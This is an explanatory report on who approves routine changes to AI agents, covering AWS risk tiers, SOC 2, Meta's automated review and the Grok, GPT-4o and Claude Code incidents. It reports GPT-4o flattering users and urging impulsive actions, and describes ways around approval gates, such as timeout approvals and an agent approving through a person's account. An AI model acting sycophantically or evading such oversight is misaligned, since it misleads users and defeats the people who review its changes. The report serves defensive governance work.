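# Delegated Approval of Routine AI Agent Changes Under a Senior Owner

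## What delegated approval is, and what counts as an agent change

Delegated approval is an arrangement in which one senior person is responsible for a class of changes to a system, while other people or automatic checks approve the ordinary ones. IT departments worked this way long before they ran AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email, a database or a code editor. Agents complicate the arrangement because they can be changed in ways that older software could not, and because they write changes themselves.

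Suppose a company's customer-service agent answers questions about returns. The agent's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, includes the line "We may refund orders returned within 30 days." An employee finds this vague and cuts the word "may". This one-word edit turns a refund at the company's discretion into a promise to every customer who asks, and the company must decide who should approve it. The head of customer service has the authority but probably not the time to read every such edit. A colleague could read it in a minute, and automatic tests could confirm that the agent still answers sample questions correctly.

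In its guidance for companies that run agents, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends classifying each change by its technical scope and, separately, by its business impact (*AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements*). A wording change with no business impact goes through quickly, while a new tool with compliance implications gets the full review. The refund edit is tiny in technical scope but has a large business impact, so a company that sorts changes by the size of the edit will approve it without a full review.

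### Changes to an agent, changes by an agent, and actions

A change to an agent is any edit to its prompt, tools, model, permissions or safeguards, so cutting the word "may" from a prompt counts. AWS's *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* recommends a full version history and documented ownership for such material because it defines how the agent behaves. IT practice has long defined "change" broadly enough to include these edits. *Speeding Up Software Delivery With Effective Change Management*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, cites a definition that covers adding, modifying or removing "anything that could have an effect on IT services". But according to AWS, most organisations apply none of the usual code controls to their prompts. One remedy AWS describes is to store the prompt alongside the code, so that an employee who wants to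 reword it must open a pull request (a change proposed for review) and pass the same peer review and tests as any other.

An agent's behaviour can change without anyone in the company changing it. AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations* lists behaviour that drifts because of model updates, with no change to the code, among the new problems of running agents. If a supplier updates the model underneath the returns agent, nobody has opened a pull request, so there is nothing to approve. The company has to pin the model version, or treat each update as a change and test the agent again. An agent can also become outdated because nobody changes it. If the company shortens its returns window and nobody updates the prompt, the agent goes on quoting the old window. No approval rule catches that, which is why AWS also suggests checking agents against current business rules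 periodically, for example every quarter.

A change by an agent is code, configuration or data that an agent has altered or proposes to alter. For example, a coding agent proposes a change when it fixes a bug in the returns website and opens a pull request. The approver has to judge whether that work is right. Approving a change to an agent is usually harder, because the approver has to predict how the agent will behave in future conversations. One edit can be both kinds of change, as when a coding agent rewrites the customer-service agent's prompt. It is then sensible to apply whichever rule is stricter.

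Approving an agent's individual action settles only that case, such as when the returns agent waits for a person to agree before refunding a customer. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets low-risk, reversible actions go ahead unattended, lets medium-risk ones go ahead while an operator is kept aware, and requires explicit human approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. Approving a change to the agent affects every later case. Suppose the agent may refund up to £50 without approval, and someone proposes raising the limit to £500. Approving that change removes human review from every later refund between those amounts, so close control of an agent's actions offers little protection if its settings are loosely controlled.

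### The delegation chain

Suppose the head of customer service decides to stop reading every prompt edit. Doing this properly takes several steps, called the delegation chain, that connect the senior person to the approval of a particular change.

1. The head of customer service accepts the risk of a class of changes, here all edits to the wording of the agent's prompt. That makes them the owner, the named person who answers for those changes whether or not they review each one.
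2. The owner writes a delegation policy: which changes someone else may approve, under what conditions, and when to refer a change upward. This one might allow corrections of spelling and tone once the tests pass, and send the owner anything that touches money, legal terms or personal data.
3. The owner names the delegates. A delegate can be a person, a fixed rule ("approve if only this file changed and all tests pass") or an AI reviewer that reads the edit and judges it.
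4. The delegate checks each proposed change against the policy, approves it or refers it upward, and leaves a record of the decision and the reason.
5. The owner keeps the power to revoke, which means being able to remove a delegate or narrow the class of changes at any time without having to win an argument first.
6. The owner checks results through retrospective review, going back over changes that have already taken effect to see whether the delegate was right to approve them as routine.

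In this scheme, a routine change is one that belongs to a category the owner has already judged low-risk, so it needs no decision from them. The owner makes that judgement at the second step, before anyone has seen the particular edit. The scheme therefore depends heavily on whether the delegate can tell which category an edit belongs to. The employee who cut "may" would probably describe the edit, in good faith, as a correction of tone. A delegate who accepts that description without checking will approve the edit without breaking the policy as written.

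Approval authority can be delegated more than once. For example, an owner may delegate to a team lead, who has an AI reviewer read changes first and, after agreeing with it for some months, lets it approve them. Nobody in the chain can pass on more authority than they received, and the owner ought to know who or what ends up approving changes. In this example, the owner is least likely to be told when the team lead lets the AI reviewer approve changes.

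### Reviewing, deciding and answering for the outcome

The word "approve" covers three jobs. Someone reviews the change by reading it and forming a view. Someone decides that it may take effect. Someone also answers for the outcome, which means explaining what happened, fixing any problems and bearing the consequences.

Kosli's *Deployment Approvals*, an entry in a software vendor's catalogue of controls, requires another person to approve a change before a developer can deploy it. That person must both understand the change and accept its risk. This works well when one experienced engineer approves another's work. Delegation divides these jobs. An AI reviewer might read and summarise the refund edit, a fixed rule might decide whether to approve it, and the head of customer service would carry the risk, having accepted it months earlier for the whole class of changes.

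Software can do the first two jobs. It cannot do the third in any useful sense, because a company can switch off an AI reviewer but cannot discipline it or ask it to make amends. A human delegate can do part of the third job by answering to the owner for following the policy. The owner answers to everyone else for writing the policy and choosing the delegate.

An owner who never reads the changes is still accountable for the approval process, because they set its limits, chose the delegate and decided how often to check. Other people can judge them on those choices. If the owner made no such choices and merely let others take over approvals, accountability is hollow, because after a failure the owner can only say that they trusted the process.

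The record has to show who did which job so that others can review the approval afterwards. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the rationale and the time of every decision about an agent's actions, and the same details suit a record of changes to the agent. The record is of little use if an agent can approve changes through a person's account, because the log then attributes the agent's decision to that person.

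### The standard change in IT service management

The idea of approving a kind of change in advance comes from IT service management, the discipline of running computer systems as a service to their users. Its best-known guidance, ITIL (originally the Information Technology Infrastructure Library), describes three types of change. *Change types* (2026), documentation from ServiceNow, which sells software for managing changes, explains how each type works in practice.

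A standard change is a low-risk, pre-authorised change that staff have often made successfully by following the same steps. The organisation assessed the risk when it approved the procedure, so each change needs neither peer approval nor review by the change advisory board, the committee that traditionally assesses proposed changes. Metro State's *Change Management*, a university's guide for its IT staff, adds that a standard change has a defined trigger, so that people know when to request it. Examples from the software company Atlassian include adding memory and replacing a failing router with an identical one.

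A normal change has no such advance approval, so someone must assess and authorise it, with effort in proportion to the risk. An emergency change is one that staff must make as soon as possible, for instance to end a major incident. Standard changes move fast because the organisation already knows the risk, while emergency changes move fast because it has decided that waiting would do more harm.

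The returns agent is an imperfect fit for the standard change. Replacing a router carries much the same risk each time, but the risk of a prompt or code edit depends on its content, even when staff follow identical steps to make it. An owner can therefore approve a boundary and a set of checks in advance, but not a proven procedure. The low-risk normal change may be a closer model. Metro State's *Change Enablement* explains that ITIL 4, the more recent version, assigns normal changes to a designated "change authority" and encourages organisations to delegate that authority to peer reviewers or automated tests, to keep work moving. ITIL therefore already allows a delegate that is not a person. But its standard change earned pre-approval through a record of success with the same task, and a company that pre-approves "small prompt edits" starts without such a record.

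### Separation of duties and SOC 2

Separation of duties is the rule that the person who makes a change may not be its only approver. This means a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes. ISACA notes that auditors have traditionally relied on this rule, together with reviews and approvals. The audit firm Sensiba observes that teams sometimes design modern development processes without it.

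Many software companies meet the rule through SOC 2, an examination in which an independent accountant reports on a company's controls over its information systems. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets the criteria in its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). The change management criterion, CC8.1, requires a company to authorise, design, document, test, approve and implement its changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures. AICPA's explanatory notes, called points of focus, place authorisation before development, and testing and approval before implementation, with a separate process for emergencies.

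CC8.1 does not prescribe review by two people. The full text of the 2020 note on approval is: "A process is in place to approve system changes prior to implementation." It does not specify who or what approves the changes. Separation of duties appears mainly under other criteria. Under CC6.3, companies consider it when they grant access to systems. Under a note to CC5.1, management separates incompatible duties and, where that is not practical, develops alternative controls.

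AICPA revised its notes in 2022, and the accounting firm Wolf & Company interprets the revision strictly in *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, saying that companies should make sure no one can approve or test their own work. The notes are not criteria, however. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, from another accounting firm, explains that a company's controls need not address every point, and that the company and its auditor should determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria. A company that uses an AI reviewer as a delegate therefore has to convince its auditor that its controls do so. It also has to follow the controls it describes, because in a type 2 examination, the fuller form, the auditor tests whether they worked throughout a period. For example, if management wrote that two engineers review every change, the auditor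 will check whether two engineers did.

CC5.3 in the 2020 text also covers much of the delegation chain. Management assigns accountability to the part of the business where the risk lies, has "competent personnel with sufficient authority" carry out the controls, and periodically reassesses its policies. The word "personnel" fits an AI reviewer awkwardly. AICPA is now consulting on new criteria, and Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft has points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring and the risks of automated decisions. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If AICPA adopts the draft, it will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, with earlier adoption optional.

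If one AI model writes a change and a second approves it, the company has formally separated the duties, but both models may share the same blind spots, especially if they are copies of one model. No wording of the rule removes this problem. In *Beyond Code Generation*, a survey of research on agents in software development, Bhati (2026) asks what independent evidence remains in that case and proposes using different kinds, such as static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it), tests that people wrote, and a trial release to a few users.

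### Blocking a bad change or finding it afterwards

A preventive control stops a bad change before it takes effect. In software, this is usually a gate, an automatic check that blocks a change until it meets set conditions, such as an approval and passing tests. A detective control finds a bad change after it takes effect. AICPA's notes on CC5.1 suggest balancing preventive controls with detective ones, and manual controls with automated ones.

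Detective controls are meant to catch two kinds of failure. A change-detection tool, of the sort AICPA describes under CC7.1, alerts staff when someone alters a critical file without authorisation. Retrospective review finds changes that were approved but should not have been, such as the refund edit. Because that edit was approved and passed its tests, a change-detection tool would not flag it.

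An owner who relies on detection can reverse a bad edit, but not always the effects it had before it was found. If the owner samples the week's edits every Friday and finds the missing "may", restoring it takes a minute, but the company has spent up to a week promising refunds and may have to honour them. Detection therefore suits changes whose effects stay small until the next check. An owner who wants to delegate more can either check more often or require a person to approve the more harmful kinds of change before they take effect.

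### More changes than people can read

Delegated approval is urgent because coding agents now propose changes faster than people can review them, which Bhati describes as a problem of capacity. If a human had to read every line, agents could work only as fast as their reviewers. Bhati proposes matching review to risk, with several independent checks for a dangerous change and far fewer for a documentation edit. This engineering proposal draws on other people's studies, and Bhati did not test it.

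Requiring the owner to approve every change also carries a risk. AWS warns that when a change process becomes too heavy, teams bypass it for urgent work and create an informal process that leaves no record. An owner who insists on approving everything may end up approving only the changes people still submit.

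## AWS's three risk tiers for changes to an agent, tested against three incidents

To avoid overloading approvers, AWS recommends matching the amount of approval to the risk of the change. *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* ("SME" means subject-matter expert) sorts changes to an agent into three risk tiers. It is part of AWS's Agentic AI Lens, a collection of recommended practices for companies that build and run agents.

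| Tier | Changes AWS places in it | What AWS requires before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Minor prompt wording, logging settings, and similar edits that cannot materially alter the agent's behaviour | Automated validation only |
| 2, medium risk | New tool integrations, structural changes to the prompt, adjustments to model parameters | Automated validation and peer review |
| 3, high risk | More autonomy, new categories of tool, model changes, changes to guardrails | Automated validation and approval by several people, including a technical lead and a business owner |

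Model parameters here are settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers. Guardrails are the rules and filters that restrict what an agent may say or do. AWS does not define how a new tool differs from a new category of tool. Presumably, connecting the returns agent to a second courier's tracking system would be tier 2, because the agent already looks up parcels, while giving it access to customers' bank details for the first time would be tier 3.

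Tier 1 delegates approval to a fixed rule, and tier 2 adds approval by a colleague. Only tier 3 changes go to someone senior enough to be the owner. AWS reports no results from companies that use these tiers, but xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have each publicly explained how a change to one of their AI products went wrong. Their accounts allow a rough test of the tiers.

### Validation first, rollback afterwards

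In every tier, automated validation runs before any person looks at the change. It includes evaluations (test tasks with a method of scoring the answers), checks that the agent still does what it did before, security scans and performance benchmarks. A change that fails never reaches a reviewer. AWS also wants companies to write down the pass mark, because approvers without objective standards make inconsistent decisions.

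AWS's default for changes that pass but still cause trouble is automatic rollback. Software monitors the agent's quality scores after release and restores the previous version if a score crosses a set threshold. Staff can also roll back by hand. AWS recommends testing rollback every quarter, since a team that has never tried it may discover during an incident that it does not work.

Automatic rollback responds only to what the scores measure. Customers would like the promises resulting from the refund edit, so a satisfaction score might well go up.

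AWS's second classification, by business impact, ought to catch this. Its levels are none, a minor adjustment, a significant process change, and a change that affects compliance. Each company has to draw up its own table of the approvals, documents and tests required for each combination of technical scope and business impact. AWS does not explain what to do when the two classifications conflict, as they do for the refund edit. The safer rule is to follow whichever is stricter, but that still requires someone to notice the business impact. No reviewer sees a tier 1 edit, so only the employee who made the refund edit could have noticed, and that employee thought it was a correction of tone.

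### When the approver does not answer

A change that waits several days for an absent approver may be forgotten, or someone may push it through outside the process. AWS therefore recommends a time limit, after which a higher-risk change goes to a backup approver and a low-risk change may be approved automatically.

The purpose of the advice on low-risk changes is unclear, because tier 1 changes need no human approver. The advice has an effect only if a company has added an approver to tier 1 or treats some tier 2 changes as low-risk. A company that added an approver wanted a person to look at these edits, and the time limit lets the edits through without that review whenever the person is busy. If the company applies the limit to tier 2, the change loses its peer review, which is the only difference between tier 2 and tier 1.

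Silence is also poor evidence of consent. The approver may be on holiday, may have missed the notification, or may have doubts but no time yet to write them down. An employee who wants to avoid a review can submit the edit just before the approver leaves for a holiday. Approval by timeout also leaves no reviewer or rationale to log, and the author is the only person involved in the change.

AWS gives different advice about an agent's individual actions. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a safe fallback when no reviewer responds in time, which typically means blocking the action. Similarly, AWS's *Add a manual approval action to a stage* says that CodePipeline, the AWS tool that moves new software through the stages before release, marks a step as failed and stops the release if nobody approves or rejects the step within seven days.

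Delay can harm customers. If an edit corrects a wrong returns window, the agent keeps misinforming them while the request waits. But the reasons for blocking are at least as strong for edits, because each one affects many conversations. An owner who is content for a class of edits to go live unread can write that into the delegation policy and drop the approver. Otherwise, the owner should send unanswered requests to a second person, whatever the tier.

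In its guidance on actions, AWS also accepts that a reviewer may approve a pattern of routine operations once and let matching actions go ahead without new approval, provided that each approval covers a specific command, form of parameter or resource and the company can revoke it. AWS advises against approving all future operations of a given type without such limits, because that in effect removes human oversight from the whole class. "Minor prompt wording" in tier 1 is a similarly open-ended class. Permission to correct spelling in the agent's greeting would be much closer to what AWS recommends for actions.

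### Grok: an edit that skipped the review

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who mention it on the social network X. In May 2025 it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about unrelated subjects. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the edit violated company policy and acknowledged that it circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes.

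By xAI's account, then, nobody with the authority to approve the edit did so. The company did not say who made it, give its wording or mention any test it passed, and its statement did not say when the edit stopped working. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the irrelevant replies went on for several hours that day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the edit.

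xAI announced that it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and a team working around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems miss.

A short political instruction might look like a tier 1 change even if its effect puts it much higher, but the tier hardly matters when an employee can edit the prompt directly. xAI needed to restrict who could write to the live prompt, so that every edit had to go through the gate. It also needed a tool to detect any difference between the live prompt and the last approved version. AWS's tiers are useful only to a company that already has such controls.

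xAI had already had a warning. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's Igor Babuschkin attributed the line to an employee who had come from OpenAI, and said xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin's view was that "the system is working as it should". It had worked as a detective control, with the public doing the detecting, but the bad line had still reached users.

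Grok failed again after xAI began publishing its prompts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI traced the failure to a code update on 7 July 2025. Grok posted antisemitic tropes, and the update was active for 16 hours, according to xAI posts reported by the broadcaster KEYT. xAI blamed several instructions, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The developer Simon Willison could not find that line in the history of xAI's published prompts. He judged xAI's manual publishing inadequate and suggested that the public copy should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. A company's private approval records need the same link to the live system, because records that employees fill in by hand will lack the edits that skipped the approval process.

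### GPT-4o: the testers' doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that steers the model in training towards some responses and away from others. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, says the company focused too much on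 short-term feedback.

The update's scores on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over their impressions and launched the update. It has not named the people who made the decision, and it later said the decision was wrong.

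The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and that OpenAI expected to finish with paying users on 29 April. Some people therefore had the sycophantic model for up to five days.

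OpenAI then changed its approval rules. One of the lessons it drew was "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It said it would block a launch over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and considering an extra phase in which volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle.

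AWS puts model changes in tier 3, which would have been the right tier for OpenAI's change but probably wouldn't have altered the outcome. A technical lead and a business owner would have had the same evidence as the people who decided at OpenAI: good scores, satisfied users and a few uneasy testers. AWS's order of work might make it harder to act on the testers' doubts, because approvers see only changes that have already passed validation. OpenAI lacked a rule that gave those doubts enough weight to stop the launch, and its new policy on qualitative evidence partly supplies one. Automatic rollback might not have helped either, since a company could easily choose user ratings as the quality score to monitor.

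On Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt of a product that 500 million people used each week, and it wrote that this quickly mitigated much of the harm. The company still had to replace the model. But if a prompt edit can offset much of the effect of a tier 3 change, a bad prompt edit can presumably do comparable damage.

### Claude Code: three changes in seven weeks

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a period of complaints about Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to three separate changes. It names no approver for any of them. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked inconsistent, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback.

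On 4 March Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the higher setting sometimes made the agent think for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits. Anthropic accepted that trade-off and explained it to users inside the product. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. AWS would call this a model parameter adjustment, which is tier 2. The tests had measured the loss correctly, but Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind. It isn't clear that a peer reviewer, probably another engineer, would have judged that better.

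On 26 March Anthropic released code to save users money when they returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The code was supposed to clear the agent's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of software test, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after release.

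AWS's tiers do not mention changes to the software around the model, though these seem to fit best in tier 2. The change in this incident had already had the peer review that tier 2 requires. Anthropic later ran its AI code reviewer on the faulty pull requests. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had the other relevant code to read, but not when it used the older Opus 4.6. A company that delegates approval to an AI reviewer should therefore record which model the reviewer used and what the model could see.

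The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Anthropic's upcoming Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so the company told it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final answers within 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and the instruction went live with the new model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation) and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A user later reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

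Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will continue the ablations, and it has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. More of its staff will use the public version of the product. If a change might make the agent less capable, Anthropic will release it gradually, with a soak period in which problems can emerge before the rollout continues.

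### Judging an edit by its size

The instruction about length is the hardest of these cases to place in AWS's tiers. Tier 1 covers only edits that cannot materially alter behaviour, which might exclude this one because it was meant to make the agent write less. Anyone who sorts edits by size would still put it in tier 1, since it was only two short sentences. It does not fit tier 2 either, because it did not restructure the prompt. AWS's examples leave no obvious place for a short new instruction, which is among the most common edits a company will want to make.

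The difficulty is partly circular, because the tier determines how much scrutiny an edit receives, but the company needs the results of that scrutiny to know the tier. Ordinary code has this problem too, though a programmer can often trace which parts of a program a line affects. A model takes in the whole prompt each time it answers, so a line about message length can affect the quality of the code it writes.

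AWS recommends that fixed rules determine the final risk rating of an agent's actions, because hostile text could cause a language model to mark a dangerous request as safe. Fixed rules are less helpful for assessing changes to prompts. A rule can confirm that an edit changes fewer than ten words in one file, but it cannot predict how those words will affect the agent's behavior.

The incidents give little reason to think that moving every prompt edit up to tier 2 would be enough. A colleague reviewing the length instruction would have seen a reasonable request and several weeks of good results, and the reviewers who read the caching change missed its bug. People are better at catching edits whose meaning is the problem. A colleague who knows the returns policy might see at once why the word "may" matters, and almost anyone would question an instruction about South African politics in a general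 chatbot. Peer review is worthwhile for those edits, but an edit that looks harmless and changes the model's behaviour unexpectedly needs tests.

Approval can also depend on who uses the agent. *Change Management and Release Planning*, a guide for financial firms that run agents on Microsoft's platforms, recommends only basic documentation for changes to a personal agent. Changes to a team's shared agent need a manager's approval. Changes to enterprise agents, including those that deal with customers, need approval from both the change advisory board and the compliance department after a 48-hour review. The advantage is that a company knows who uses an agent before it runs any test. The disadvantage is that even correcting a typo in the returns agent would require the 48-hour review and both approvals.

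The same guide lets three named roles roll back a change immediately without asking anyone, as long as they document it within 24 hours. This exception is sensible because restoring a version that worked last week is usually safer than introducing a new one. Other industries have their own ways to avoid judging a change by its size. Meta gives code changes a statistical risk score, and medical device law lets a manufacturer specify some changes in advance.

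### Whether better tests solve the problem

A defender of tier 1 can reply that the length instruction exposed a gap in Anthropic's tests, and that companies can close such gaps. The facts support this quite well, because Anthropic's broader evaluations did find the drop. If the company had run them before 16 April, automated validation could have stopped the edit without a human approver. Anthropic seems to agree, since its new measures are mostly better testing and slower release, and none requires a more senior person to approve prompt edits.

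The tests have to be behavioural, meaning that they run the real agent and check what it does. Red Hat (2026), a software company, points out that unit tests, which check small pieces of a program in isolation, replace the language model with canned responses. These tests can show that the surrounding code works, but an agent can pass all of them and still choose the wrong tool or leak personal data.

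AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* also recommends shadow tests, in which the new version receives a copy of real traffic while users see only the old version's answers. AWS advises keeping known failures as tests that run on every behavioural change, so that an old mistake does not return unnoticed.

Shadow tests would probably reveal the refund edit's effect. The company could run the old and new prompts on the same 200 customer questions and count how often each version promises a refund. If the rate rises from 5% to 60%, the edit is not minor, however short it is. To avoid the circularity, the company could give the edit a provisional tier, run the tests, and move the edit up if behaviour changes by more than an agreed amount. AWS already puts validation before human review, so the company would only have to let the results change the tier.

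Small losses are much harder to detect. Suppose a coding agent completes 80% of its test tasks and an edit lowers the true rate to 77%. If the company runs each version on 100 tasks, the measured difference has a standard error of about 5.8 percentage points, so random variation can easily hide a real drop of 3 points. The company needs about 2,900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. It needs fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks and it compares the results task by task. A large AI developer can do that many runs for every prompt edit, but a retailer with one returns agent may not be able to.

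Adding more evaluations causes more false alarms. If a company runs 20 independent evaluations and each has a 5% chance of failing a harmless edit, about 64% of harmless edits will fail at least one. A person must then rejoin the approval process to decide which failures to ignore. The company can make each evaluation's threshold more lenient, but it will then miss more of the small losses.

Tests also tend to cover failures someone has already thought of. OpenAI knew about sycophancy but had no release test for it, and Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the kind of idle session in which the caching bug appeared. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* warns that if a company never refreshes its test sets, "scores stay green while real-world failure modes go undetected". Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to find the problems in Claude Code.

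Better tests can therefore make small edits safe to delegate when the company can name the likely harms, measure them with enough runs, and release slowly enough to limit the harms it did not foresee. On this evidence, an owner could reasonably treat a change to an agent as routine if it meets all of these conditions:

- The change went through the gate, and software has confirmed that the live version matches the approved one.
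- It does not touch a subject that the owner has reserved, such as money, legal terms, personal data or politics, and it gives the agent no new tools, permissions or autonomy.
- The company has compared the new version with the current one, using the same build that customers use, and the difference in behaviour is within limits that the owner set beforehand.
- The company has tested the change together with everything else in the same release. OpenAI's changes looked good separately, and Anthropic found that the length instruction did its harm in combination with other prompt edits.
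- Only a few users receive the change at first, and a named person can restore the old version without asking permission.
- No tester or reviewer has raised a doubt that is still unanswered.

A spelling correction would usually meet these conditions. The refund edit would fail because it concerns money, but only if a person or tool checks the text for reserved subjects instead of relying on the author's description. The length instruction might well have passed the tests Anthropic had on 16 April. If it had, a gradual release would have limited how many users it affected.

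## How Meta lets low-risk code changes land without a human reviewer

Meta used to require a person to review every change to its code. In an article about speeding up reviews, Meta (2022) wrote that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception". A diff is Meta's name for a pull request, and it lands when it joins the shared code. Meta now lets software approve and land some changes that no reviewer has read. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe this system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), and report its results in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. They work for Meta, so they are assessing their own company's system.

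### Code growth and review delays

Coding agents have increased the number and size of code changes at Meta. In one year, the significant lines of code in each change that a person landed rose by 105.9%. Changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of that growth to AI agents. If both increases describe the same developers, each was submitting about three times as much code as a year earlier. Meanwhile, a falling share of changes got a review within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

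Other companies have the same problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so had an interest in that answer. The survey also found that 47% of respondents' organisations rely on coding agents to review their own code, and that only 14% have clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

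### Sorting and exclusions

RADAR starts by sorting each change according to whether a person or a bot wrote it. It then divides the bots' changes by source:

- A deterministic codemod is a program that makes the same fully specified edit in many places, such as replacing one function name with another.
- An AI codemod has a language model write each edit, so the result can vary with the surrounding code.
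- A runbook is a preset prompt for one kind of change, such as removing dead code or fixing broken tests. Meta's coding agent, RACER, follows the runbook, checks its work in an isolated environment and submits the change.

RADAR leaves any change, whether from a bot or a person, to human reviewers if it touches open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, or code in scope for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), the US law that requires listed companies to keep controls over their financial reporting. To skip human review, a bot's change must also come from a source that Meta has already admitted to the system. A person's change must be finished, never previously rejected, and free of certain phrases and files.

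These exclusions work like the reserved subjects in the refund example. Software applies them mainly by checking what the change touches, so an author's honest mistake in describing a change cannot bypass them.

### The Diff Risk Score

The Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, a fault serious enough to disrupt a live service. An earlier version was a conventional statistical model that used about a dozen facts about each change, such as how many files it modified, whether those files had been involved in an incident before, and how many changes the author had landed.

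Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained language models to do the same job. Each model learned to predict, from the title, test plan and code of past changes, whether a change had caused an incident (labeled 1) or not (labeled 0). The risk score for a new change is the probability that the model assigns to "1".

RADAR uses the score as a percentile, so a limit of 20 admits only the 20% of changes that look safest. This means the limit does not fix how much risk Meta accepts. If agents start submitting riskier code across the board, a limit of 50 will still admit the safest half of changes once Meta updates the ranking, even though that half is riskier than it used to be.

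Meta originally built the score to let safer changes land during code freezes, the periods around holidays and major events when it blocked most changes. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, report that in the winter 2023 freeze Meta held back only 16% of changes, and that engineers landed about a third of those by giving a reason. Compared with the year before, 42% more changes landed and outages fell by 52%. In a historical test, the score also caught more of the dangerous changes than experts' lists of important files did.

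That is encouraging, but at the time Meta required a person to review every change, including those let through based on the score. RADAR uses the score to help decide which changes need no human reviewer.

The score is also trained on code changes, which may be too narrow for an owner of AI agents. According to Meta (2025), configuration changes are another large cause of incidents, and the company has built separate models to predict their risk. Many companies store an agent's prompt as configuration, so a score like RADAR's may miss a dangerous prompt edit.

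### The AI reviewer and the delay before landing

A language model then reads the change itself. It compares each part with a list of safe edits, including formatting, comments, extra logging, new tests and the removal of dead code. It also looks for risk signals, such as a suspected bug, a security hole, slower performance or a large structural change. If it finds any, the change goes to a person. If it finds none, it may approve the change only if every part fits a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

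Adams and colleagues do not report how often a change with a confidence score of 8 or more is faulty, so the score is hard to interpret. The list of safe edits is also less restrictive than it looks, because the reviewer may pass a change that alters how a program works if it judges the change correct and low-risk.

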